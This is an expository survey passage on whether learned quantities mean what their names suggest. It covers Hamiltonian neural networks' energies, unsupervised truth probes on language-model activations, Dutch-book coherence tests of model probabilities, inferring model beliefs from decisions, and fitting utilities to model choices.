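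Recent papers treat this freedom more carefully. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) includes a test in which different permitted energy functions produce identical trajectories. *Learning Schwarzschild Geodesic Motion with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) models motion around a black hole using the Lagrangian, a function related to H that also determines motion. It warns that a network can predict the right accelerations from a Lagrangian that lacks the expected physical form. *An Energy-Based Conservative-Dissipative Latent Neural Evolution Operator for Magnetization Dynamics* (2026) uses the slopes of a learned quantity, which never increases, to drive a model of a magnet. The paper calls this quantity "not physically calibrated" and advises against using it as a physical energy or comparing its values between training runs.

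### Which part of the constraint helps

If Hamiltonian networks predict well because they conserve energy, their success is some evidence that H works as an energy. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested this by separating the parts of the constraint. They used pendulums made of several rigid links, described by angles, and pendulums made of several springs, described by x and y coordinates. After training, they simulated each system for 20 times as long as the training sequences.

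The Hamiltonian networks simulated the motion more accurately than ordinary ones. But when a Hamiltonian and an ordinary network were equally accurate, they violated conservation of the true energy by about the same amount. The Hamiltonian networks conserved their own H, which was not exactly the true energy, and the error in the true energy grew steadily with time in both kinds of network.

Gruver and colleagues then considered symplectic structure, the geometric property that distinguishes Hamiltonian motion from other motion. It implies that a cloud of starting states keeps its volume as it moves. They added a penalty that pushed an ordinary network towards symplectic structure, but even with the best coefficient it made almost no difference to long simulations. In some systems, the networks that came closest to being symplectic predicted worse.

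The benefit came from second-order structure, the assumption that forces change velocity and velocity changes position. A network with this assumption built in only has to learn the acceleration. Gruver and colleagues added it to ordinary networks, which then did almost as well as Hamiltonian ones on many systems, even without a constraint to conserve energy.

The main exception was systems described by angles. On the linked pendulums, Hamiltonian networks kept an advantage even over ordinary networks with second-order structure. Gruver and colleagues' explanation is that H is fairly simple for these pendulums, while the accelerations derived from it have many more terms, so H is easier to learn. For the spring pendulums, where H and the accelerations are about equally complex, the ordinary network did as well or slightly better. On two other systems, a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, an ordinary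 network without second-order structure did best, possibly because the other networks were hard to train.

They also tested the networks on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robots' motors add energy and their feet hit the ground, so energy is not conserved. Hamiltonian networks did worse than ordinary ones on every robot, and ordinary networks with second-order structure did best.

A more recent comparison suggests that energy conservation is more useful. In *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026) trained an ordinary network with 8,642 parameters and a Hamiltonian one with 8,577 on the same data, and simulated both with the same numerical method. After about 16 swings of a pendulum, the Hamiltonian network's energy had drifted 42 times less, and its mean squared trajectory error was 15.8 times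 smaller. For a planet's orbit, its energy drifted 8 times less and its angular momentum 4.2 times less, although angular momentum played no part in the training. With only eight training trajectories for the pendulum, however, the ordinary network was about twice as accurate.

The Hamiltonian network's energy error also stopped growing within the first swing, which seems to conflict with the steady growth that Gruver and colleagues observed. The error probably levelled off because this network learned H very accurately. Gruver and colleagues show that if the error in the learned H, ignoring a constant offset, never exceeds some amount, the true energy can drift by at most twice that amount. But they warn that small errors in the slopes of H can add up to a large error in H. In the pendulum test, the largest error in H over the range of starting states was about 0.0002, and the energy drifted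 by about the same amount.

Kemunto and colleagues' ordinary network had no second-order structure, so their results do not show whether that structure alone would have closed the gap. The results do give good evidence that H was close to the energy in this case. With the added constant removed, the two typically differed by 0.01% of the range of energies. The researchers could make this comparison because they knew the pendulum's true energy and had given the network the true coordinates.

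### Kinetic energy, potential energy and friction

Some models go further and give each part of H a physical label. *Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Khoo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that computes H by adding the outputs of two smaller networks, one that receives only positions and one that receives only momenta. The position network should therefore learn the potential energy and the momentum network the kinetic energy. The paper's formulas use T for potential energy and V for kinetic energy, the reverse of the usual convention, but this does not affect any calculation.

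Khoo and colleagues had to set both outputs to zero at the origin before comparing them with the true energies, because adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other leaves H unchanged. They also trained the most accurate version on extra examples, made by combining the position from one observation with the momentum from another. This is legitimate when H is the sum of a function of position and a function of momentum, because the force then depends only on position and the velocity only on momentum.

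The same version made better predictions than a standard Hamiltonian network. In the chaotic Hénon–Heiles system, its error in the final position was 0.186, compared with 0.531 for the standard network. For a chain of ten coupled oscillators, the errors were 0.575 and 1.71. The names "kinetic" and "potential" are well supported here, but much of that support comes from people having already sorted the inputs into positions and momenta.

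Friction makes the parts harder to separate. For a pendulum, mass times acceleration equals the force from the potential minus the damping times the velocity, so multiplying the mass, the potential and the damping all by five leaves the motion unchanged. Bhardwaj and Bajaj (2026), in *PHAST*, argue that fixing either the mass or the potential makes the other parts identifiable, but leaving both free does not. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) similarly fixes the kinetic energy to its true form, so the data determine the potential up to a constant wherever they cover the possible positions.

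Bhardwaj and Bajaj trained models on positions alone and scored their forecasts separately from their estimates of the damping. A negative R² means that the estimates were worse than always guessing the average:

| Mass and potential | Pendulum: forecast error | Pendulum: damping R² | Cart with a pole: forecast error | Cart with a pole: damping R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.064 | 1.00 | 0.033 | −1.10 |
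| Partly known | 0.056 | 0.18 | 0.014 | −0.24 |
| Unknown | 0.737 | Far below 0 | 0.243 | Far below 0 |

The partly informed models made the best forecasts, though their "damping" was mostly wrong. Bhardwaj and Bajaj explain that a damping term can absorb errors elsewhere in the model, which stabilises its forecasts. Even when given neither the mass nor the potential, their model forecast the pendulum better than the best general-purpose sequence model they tested, which had an error of 0.954. A model can therefore have the right mathematical form and forecast better than other models while its named parts have the wrong values.

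The cart also shows that a model can estimate an identifiable quantity badly. The cart's mass and potential were known, which should have been enough to determine the damping, but the model's estimates were still worse than guessing the average.

### Two thermometers

With laboratory systems, researchers can compare a learned quantity with the true one. When that comparison isn't possible, they can at least check whether different models agree. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) makes this agreement a requirement, called measurement stability. Suppose several models come from training procedures that are all acceptable ways to measure the same quantity. The measurement is stable if the models give equivalent readings for the same observations in every setting where the quantity keeps its meaning. Readings are equivalent if they differ only by an admissible transformation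 of the scale.

No test of a single model can establish this. A model can be accurate on new data, give correct uncertainty estimates and tolerate noise, yet another model that passes the same tests can give systematically different readings.

Žliobaitė's case study uses records from an air-quality monitor. Two linear models estimate the temperature from the absolute humidity, the relative humidity, and readings from two chemical sensors, with a different pair of sensors for each model. Žliobaitė trained both models on the first 60% of the records and tested them on the last 20%, leaving a gap so that conditions would have time to change.

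The models had similar errors on the later records, their uncertainty estimates were about equally reliable, and adding noise to the inputs harmed them about equally. But the difference between their readings varied systematically with the true temperature. Averaging many readings would remove random noise but not this difference, so someone studying hot days could reach different conclusions depending on which model they used. Žliobaitė concludes that neither output counts as a valid measurement of temperature, even though both are useful predictions.

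That conclusion may be too strong. Absolute humidity is how much water the air holds, and relative humidity is that amount as a share of the most it could hold at its current temperature. Dividing absolute humidity by relative humidity gives this maximum, which depends almost entirely on temperature, so the two inputs the models share nearly determine the temperature. A linear model cannot divide one input by another, which may explain most of the disagreement. More flexible models might agree much better.

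The definition also allows some systematic disagreement. Temperature in degrees Celsius is on an interval scale, so if one model's readings were a straight-line function of the other's, the definition would treat the difference as a change of units. That standard is lenient for two models that both learned from Celsius readings, but it is right for Hamiltonian networks trained on video, whose learned energies have no units. Researchers could train two such networks on the same videos and plot one learned energy against the other. A straight line would mean that the networks differ only in scale and zero point, while a curve would show the kind of distortion that turned energies of 1 and 2 into 9 and 50.

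Agreement would still not prove that either model is right. Two networks that assume a frictionless pendulum may agree closely on a conserved quantity that the real pendulum does not have.

### Theory as a reason to trust the internals

Few scientific models can be checked against a known energy or thermometer, so it matters whether a well-chosen architecture is itself a reason to trust a model's internals. Kieval argues that it is in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*. Scientists usually learn about the world from a model by assigning meanings to its parts and reasoning about them. They rarely do this with a general-purpose network, and instead read off its predictions. On many philosophical accounts, such a network does not represent its subject at all.

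Kieval thinks that background theory can partly fill this gap. When scientists choose an architecture because it fits what they know about a subject, they restrict what the network can learn. Kieval calls this "indirect characterization" and says it gives defeasible warrant (a good reason that later evidence could overturn) for thinking that the network's internal representations track real structure. The example is AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes. Its design pushes the estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one.

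Experiments on planetary motion support part of this argument. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that a general-purpose transformer predicted orbits accurately without learning Newton's law of gravity. The researchers recovered different laws from it when they used different slices of data. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attribute part of the failure to how positions were encoded. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were neighbours.

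Liu and colleagues gave their transformers continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network could use. In Newton's mechanics, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one, because together they give the planet's location and velocity. When the network could use only two positions, a linear map recovered the gravitational force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but a linear map could recover the size and shape of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998. The two-position limit was based on second-order structure, the same assumption that helped in Gruver and colleagues' experiments, and it changed which quantities were easiest to read from the network.

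The network with 100 positions made the better predictions, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have meant choosing the network that represented forces less clearly. The linear maps do not show that either network uses the quantities they recover. The researchers also had to know which quantities to look for.

Kieval's conclusion is modest enough to allow for this. Kieval argues that we are justified in thinking a network has learned something general about its subject, but concedes that the content of its internal representations remains largely inaccessible. That justification does not establish which representation stands for what. The triangle inequality, for example, holds for the lengths of the shortest walking routes between towns as well as for distances between amino acids.

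The warrant also depends on the theory being true of the particular system. Conservation of energy is a good reason to use a Hamiltonian network for a planet, a weaker one for a pendulum with friction and a bad one for a walking robot. Evidence that the robot's motors are running defeats the warrant, however well the network conserves its own H.

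## Model outputs and probes held to the probability axioms

The axioms of probability hold for every claim, whereas conservation of energy fails for a walking robot. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, its negation has a 30% chance. Enforcing this rule never forces a network into error, as enforcing a false law of mechanics can, but a great many wrong answers also satisfy it. Researchers have applied it both to probes inside language models and to the probabilities that the models give in their answers.

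### A probe trained without answers

A language model that imitates human text may repeat a common misconception even if its activations distinguish the misconception from the truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a way to read the truth from the activations. A probe trained on labelled answers might do it, but people can label only the questions they can already answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses no answers:

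1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train a probe to turn each text's activations into a probability that the text is true.

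If the probe gives the "Yes" text probability p⁺ and the "No" text p⁻, the loss for that question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term favors confident outputs by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

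Answers of 0.1 and 0.9 also have a loss of 0.01, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result, though they described how questions containing "and" could in principle be used to identify the "true" end.

The probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' outputs were right 67.2% of the time, after correcting for their bias towards one answer, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting several wrongly answered questions at the start of the text. For one model, UnifiedQA, output accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. On these questions, the probe had found something that tracked the truth better than the outputs did.

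### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can be consistent in this way. Burns and colleagues had expected this of few features other than truth.

Let h be any rule that gives each question a 1 or a 0. For example, h could be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text.

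- The consistency term is zero, because p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) = h − (1 − (1 − h)) = h − h = 0.
- The confidence term is zero, because either h or 1 − h is always 0.
- Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a loss below zero, and this one is optimal.
- The method's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is (h + h)/2 = h.

So this probe answers "yes" to "Are whales fish?" and "no" to "Is Paris in France?", with a perfect score.

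A second theorem uses a slightly corrected loss to cover probes that are less than certain. Suppose a probe gives 0.8 and 0.3 to the two texts of a question. Replacing these with 0.2 and 0.7 reverses the answer but leaves the loss the same. This admissible transformation is very damaging because it can apply to any subset of the questions. Ten questions therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of answers with equal loss.

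These theorems do not show that training will find an arbitrary feature, or that a linear probe could express it. In practice, the probe tends to find the most prominent feature in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained probes on whether each review was positive or negative. They then added a meaningless word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of both texts in each pair, choosing the word at random for each review. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance, 50%. Of 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights, a substantial number identified the inserted word every time.

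In a more realistic version, the text included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion, mostly regardless of the review. They may not have been detecting her opinion, however. As the researchers point out, each text ended with "positive" or "negative", so a probe could get the same results by checking whether that word matched the one in Alice's sentence.

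In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, but it never stated her view of the text in question. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave the wrong answer Alice would give for new texts about companies, though they did well on other topics.

The probability rule may also have contributed little to the method's original success. Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without enforcing consistency. The two gave similar answers, so most of the benefit seems to come from comparing pairs of texts that differ only in their last word.

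### Probes trained with labels

Labels rule out "Banana" and "Shed", which don't match the right answers, but other features can still coincide with truth on the labelled examples. Herrmann and Levinstein describe such a case in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Azaria and Mitchell had trained accurate probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

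Marks and Tegmark later found that the direction separating true from false can differ between closely related kinds of sentence, such as positive and negative statements about cities. One explanation they considered is that language models represent the truth of several types of statement without a single feature for truth. They also found that probes for more complex sentences worked better in later layers. A model may need to evaluate "A" and "B" before it can evaluate "A and B", so a probe that reads only one layer could miss a representation that appears in different layers for different sentences.

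All these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and some newer models may be harder to mislead. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a model trained to follow instructions was harder to distract, and it took five statements of Alice's opinion to produce a clear effect. But the theorems depend only on the loss, so they apply to probes on any model.

### Bets that cannot lose

We can apply the same axioms to the probabilities a model states in its answers. In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out what happens to people who must bet at the probabilities they state. A stated probability of 0.6 acts as a price of 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if false. Anyone may buy or sell tickets at that price.

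Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation. A bettor sells the model one ticket on each statement, and each ticket pays 0.50 if its statement is true. At the model's probabilities, the tickets sell for 0.30 and 0.25, so the bettor receives 0.55. Exactly one of the statements is true, so the bettor pays out 0.50 either way and keeps 0.05.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees someone a loss. De Finetti's theorem, a representation theorem like Hölder's result for rods, says that stated probabilities for a finite set of claims allow no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution agrees with all of them. One direction is easy to prove. If such a distribution exists, every ticket costs its average payout under that distribution. Every combination of bets then has an average profit of zero, so none can make a profit in every case. The other direction,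 which is harder to prove, is that if no distribution fits, a bettor can always construct a Dutch book.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the theorem to evaluate and train language models. The penalty is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee when the bets add up to one unit. For a claim and its negation, this is half the distance between the sum of their probabilities and one. For larger sets of claims, a computer can find it by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints. (Andrews proposes similar penalties based on theorems about utility.)

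The proposal is attractive because it doesn't require knowing which claims are true. Also, because the theorem holds in both directions, a penalty of zero means that the answers pass every possible test of probabilistic coherence.

But a model can be badly wrong and incur no penalty. If it gives 0.9 to "Paris is in Italy" and 0.1 to its negation, a bettor who sells half a ticket on each collects 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, which is exactly what the bettor will have to pay out. Andrews lists this as the first limitation of the proposal, under the heading "Coherence is not enough", and recommends the penalty only as an addition to other training signals.

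Testing a probe on more combinations of claims rules out some wrong interpretations of what it detects. The probe that detects animals would give 0 to "Paris is in Italy" but 1 to "cats are mammals and Paris is in Italy", because the second mentions an animal. That breaks the axioms, since a combination can't be more probable than one of its parts. But the axioms can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for what is true in a consistent work of fiction, or for what a consistent person believes, because all three obey the same rules. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to last, because it is useful for a language model to represent what many different people believe.

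### Training a model to avoid the bets

Andrews reports no training experiments, but in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained small language models with a similar penalty. One kind of bet exploited differences between a claim and its negation, and the other exploited differences between the answers to the same question asked as yes-or-no in Russian and as true-or-false in English.

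The first experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which also learned to answer factual questions. The typical guaranteed profit from negations was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 with training on the facts alone. But in two of the four runs, the model ended up guessing on questions that required a short chain of reasoning. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of failure. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of 0.5. In the other, its probabilities were extreme and consistent with one another but no longer related to whether the claims were true.

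The next experiment added a penalty for the squared error on claims whose truth was known. This table shows the guaranteed profit that remained:

| Training | Profit from negations (median) | Profit from changes of format (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and squared error | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, squared error and betting penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

With all three parts, the model answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% when trained on facts alone. Eight of ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy set in advance. The betting penalty made the answers agree with one another, while the known answers kept them consistent with the facts. This balance did not always hold, since one of four runs on a larger model with the same settings got only 51.3% of facts right.

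Dragonevskiy proposes to define a model's understanding of a word by how little a bettor can win from its answers. This definition has the same problem as Bridgman's operational definitions. A model that answers 0.5 to every claim and every negation would lose nothing on either kind of bet in these experiments, so by that test it would understand perfectly. Dragonevskiy accepts that coherence is not sufficient for knowledge and reports a related problem. The larger model, which had no training against the bets, seemed almost perfectly coherent by the main measure but was also close to certain about almost everything. A model that answers only 0 or 1 can pass the negation test by reversing its answer when the claim is negated.

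### How coherent current models are

In September 2026, *Beyond Calibration*, by Li, He and Li, compared Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose language model with public weights. Some questions were about whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Others were about whether a medical study's findings supported a yes, a no or neither. For each of the three possible labels, the researchers asked separately whether it was true that the label applied and whether it was true that it did not.

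They read Qwen's probabilities in two ways. One was the softmax probability that the first word of its answer would be "yes", and the other was the number it wrote when asked for a probability. The results cover 480 pairs of questions:

| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from one | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 6.7% |
| Qwen, written number | 0.122 | 11.9% |
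| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | 41.7% |

A bettor could guarantee a profit on a single pair equal to half the distance in the middle column. The last column matters to anyone who acts on whichever answer is above 0.5. Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs when its answers were judged by their first word.

Jev was the most coherent on average, but its errors were about five times as large as random variation between repeated requests could explain. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, when they should add up to 1 because exactly one label applies. If those probabilities were the prices of tickets that pay 1 when their label applies, a bettor who sold a third of a ticket on each label would make a profit of about 0.047 whichever label applied.

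The two methods of reading probabilities from Qwen erred in opposite directions, even though they used the same network and the same questions. The first-word probabilities of a statement and its negation summed to less than 1, while the written probabilities summed to slightly more than 1. A claim about how coherent a model is should therefore specify how its probabilities were read.

In October, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on a more demanding rule, the law of total probability. In one example, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. One of them, the Vigoum Gazette, may be careful or careless. The probability that the plant will close must equal

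P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless)

The correct values are 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. The gap between the direct answer and the calculated one is in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap persisted across them:

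| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Correlation between gap and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The persistent gap can be larger than the average gap, as it is for DeepSeek, because it gives extra weight to a few large errors. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from instability. Averaging several answers would therefore reduce GLM's gap but leave most of Gemini's inconsistencies.

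In the two most coherent models, the direct and calculated answers differed by less than two percentage points on average. Some of that agreement only reflects good arithmetic, since two correct calculations are bound to agree. On the simpler questions that supplied every number, no model had an average gap above 0.055. When the claim combined several parts, most models had larger gaps even with every number supplied, and every model's gap grew when words such as "usually" replaced the numbers. Haiku's average gap on these questions was 0.38 with numbers and 0.80 with words.

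The last column of the table shows why coherence is useful even though it doesn't guarantee truth. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer. When the gap was above 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less, though the two most coherent models had very few gaps that large. As Potash notes, part of this link is mechanical, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be wrong. But the gap doesn't identify which one. When Gemini's two answers disagreed strongly, the calculated one was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Haiku. A small gap also proves little, since two estimates can agree and both be wrong.

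### Which of these numbers are beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein treat their four standards for belief (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) as matters of degree. They require accuracy only on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. For coherence, they also require a belief to stay the same when the wording changes.

Contrast-consistent search does poorly on these criteria. Its probes were moderately accurate, and some of them transferred between unrelated tasks, which is evidence of uniformity. But training made the probes coherent on negations, so their coherence there is little evidence about the language model. Their accuracy disappeared when a more prominent feature was present, and neither their accuracy nor their loss showed that the language model used the information they extracted.

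Probabilities that models state have a better claim to being meaningful, because nothing forces those answers to agree. The best current models are quite accurate and coherent, at least on Potash's questions. A harder test is whether models use these probabilities when they make decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this on medical cases without examining the models' internals. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked them to diagnose the patient or decline to.

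Suppose a model outputs a 30% risk of an illness for each patient in a large group but diagnoses only some of them. If that risk reflects all the model's information about the illness, the patients it diagnoses should be ill no more often than the rest. If they are ill more often, its diagnoses use information that the 30% figure leaves out. This test requires no assumption about how the model weighs missed illnesses against false alarms.

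None of the 16 combinations of model and medical task passed, though the failures were often small. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability improved predictions of the patient's condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model. Only one combination clearly failed a second test, which checked whether choices moved consistently in one direction as the stated risk rose. Models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities well did not necessarily obey the law of total probability well.

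In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a model's beliefs from what it does. They asked each of nine models 16 questions about every case in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three of the questions asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. They then tried to explain all 16 of a model's answers about a case with a single number z between 0 and 1, their candidate for the model's degree of belief.

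Without restrictions this would be trivial, because one number with enough decimal places can encode any 16 answers. An unrestricted alignment map can find any algorithm in a network for a similar reason. So the researchers required each decision to depend on z in a simple way:

log-odds of acting = a + b × (log-odds of z), with b positive

Here a and b are fixed for each question, so a higher z always makes the action more likely. They fitted a and b on some cases, then inferred z for a new case from part of a model's answers and predicted the rest. For the strongest models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

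In the best models, a single stated probability did nearly as well as the z inferred from all the other answers, recovering over 90% of its predictive performance above guessing. For example, if the inferred z ordered 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ordered 86% correctly, the stated probability would recover 36 of the 40 points above the 50% expected from guessing, or 90%. In weaker models, the stated probability was a much worse summary, and z itself was less predictive.

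This is better evidence of belief than a sum close to one, because the number can be used to predict decisions, and those predictions could fail. It also supports uniformity. When the researchers fitted the formula on two of the areas, it still accurately predicted the strongest models' decisions in the third. They also described the same choice in different ways. A bet that gains two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above one third. The same threshold applies to acting when a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. The strongest model treated such descriptions nearly alike, while weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was called a bet.

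The evidence is limited to questions about a single yes-or-no fact and a single decision. A belief may also be a property of one conversation more than of the model as a whole. When Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case several times before stating a probability, differences in the reasoning text accounted for about half of the variation in the answers for that case.

Predicting a model's answers well doesn't reveal what inside the model produced them. In these studies, the models stated probabilities and made decisions in separate conversations, so the stated number can't have caused the decision. At most, both came from a common source. Herrmann and Levinstein wanted to find that source inside the network, partly because in 2024 they thought language models had too narrow a range of behaviour for anyone to infer beliefs from it alone. Smolin and Wilder have weakened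 that argument, at least for simple decisions, but they leave open whether a belief must also have a particular internal form. One test would be to look for a direction in the activations that matches z, change the activations along it, and see whether all 16 answers shift as the formula predicts.

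## Consistent choices, fitted utilities and behaviour outside the choice test

Researchers infer a model's values from its choices much as Smolin and Wilder inferred beliefs. If the model regularly picks one outcome over another, the researchers give the outcome it picks a higher number, called its utility. As with the lengths of rods, representation and uniqueness theorems establish when such numbers exist and how much they can vary.

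### What the utility theorems fix

Suppose someone ranks no prize, a book and a bicycle from worst to best. The utilities 0, 1 and 2 represent this ranking, and so do 0, 1 and 100, because only the order matters. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern learned more from preferences by including gambles. Their theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
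- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: replacing part of two gambles with the same chance of some third thing doesn't change which gamble is better.

Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is some utility function for which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility (the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). The theorem shows only that the person chooses as if they calculated expected utilities, which they need not actually do.

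To find the utilities, we can set no prize at 0 and the bicycle at 1. If the person is indifferent between the book and a 30% chance of the bicycle, the book has a utility of 0.3. Multiplying everything by 10 and adding 5 gives 5, 8 and 15, which fit equally well, since 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 5 = 8. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 0.09 and 1, which wrongly predict that the person prefers the gamble to the book. Utility is therefore on an interval scale, like temperature in degrees Celsius.

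Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem uses a record of what someone bought at known prices, without any gambles. Suppose a shopper spends 12 each week. In the first week, apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 5 loaves. In the second week, the prices swap, and the shopper buys 5 apples and 2 loaves. Each week, the other basket would have cost only 9. If the shopper always likes having more, each basket would need a higher utility than the other, which is impossible. Afriat proved that some utility function fits the record if and only if the record contains no contradictory cycle like this, of any length.

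Now suppose the shopper buys 8 apples and 2 loaves one week, then 2 apples and 8 loaves the next. Each basket again costs 12 when it is bought, but the other would have cost 18, so the shopper could not afford the other basket in either week. The record passes Afriat's test, but a record this short can fail to settle even the order of the baskets, since some of the utility functions that fit it rank the first higher and others rank the second higher. Andrews's proposed penalties for inconsistent choices rest on theorems of this kind, so a model could avoid the penalties and still have almost any values.

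### Trading beliefs against values

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in a gamble as given. In ordinary decisions, an observer has to infer both how likely someone thinks each state of the world is and how much they care about what happens in it. If utility may depend on the state, choices alone can't separate the two. Suppose someone decides whether to take an umbrella:

| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
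|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| **Changed probability** | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| Take the umbrella | 12 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 5.33 | 4 |

The lower half of the table multiplies every utility in the rain by 2 and every utility in the dry by 2/3. Because 0.25 × 2 and 0.75 × 2/3 are both 0.5, the expected utility of every action stays the same. So someone who thinks rain is as likely as not makes the same choices as someone who thinks it 25% likely but gives three times as much weight to what happens when it rains.

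The usual solution is to assume that a prize is worth the same in every state, so that bets reveal probabilities, but we cannot confirm that assumption from choices. The post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* asks why people nonetheless divide their preferences into beliefs and values in one particular way. One tentative answer in the discussion is that this division makes communication easier, because people who share starting beliefs can pass on their conclusions without all the evidence behind them.

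Researchers can ask a language model for its probabilities separately from its choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this and then fits the utilities that best explain the model's choices. The fitted utilities are right only if the model acts on the probabilities it states, and no model fully did so in the medical tests of *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. For example, a model that treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad will diagnose the illness when the probability it acts on is above 50%. If it states 20% when that probability is 50%, an observer would conclude that it considers a missed illness four times as bad as a false alarm.

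### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always outputs "A" is scored as indifferent.

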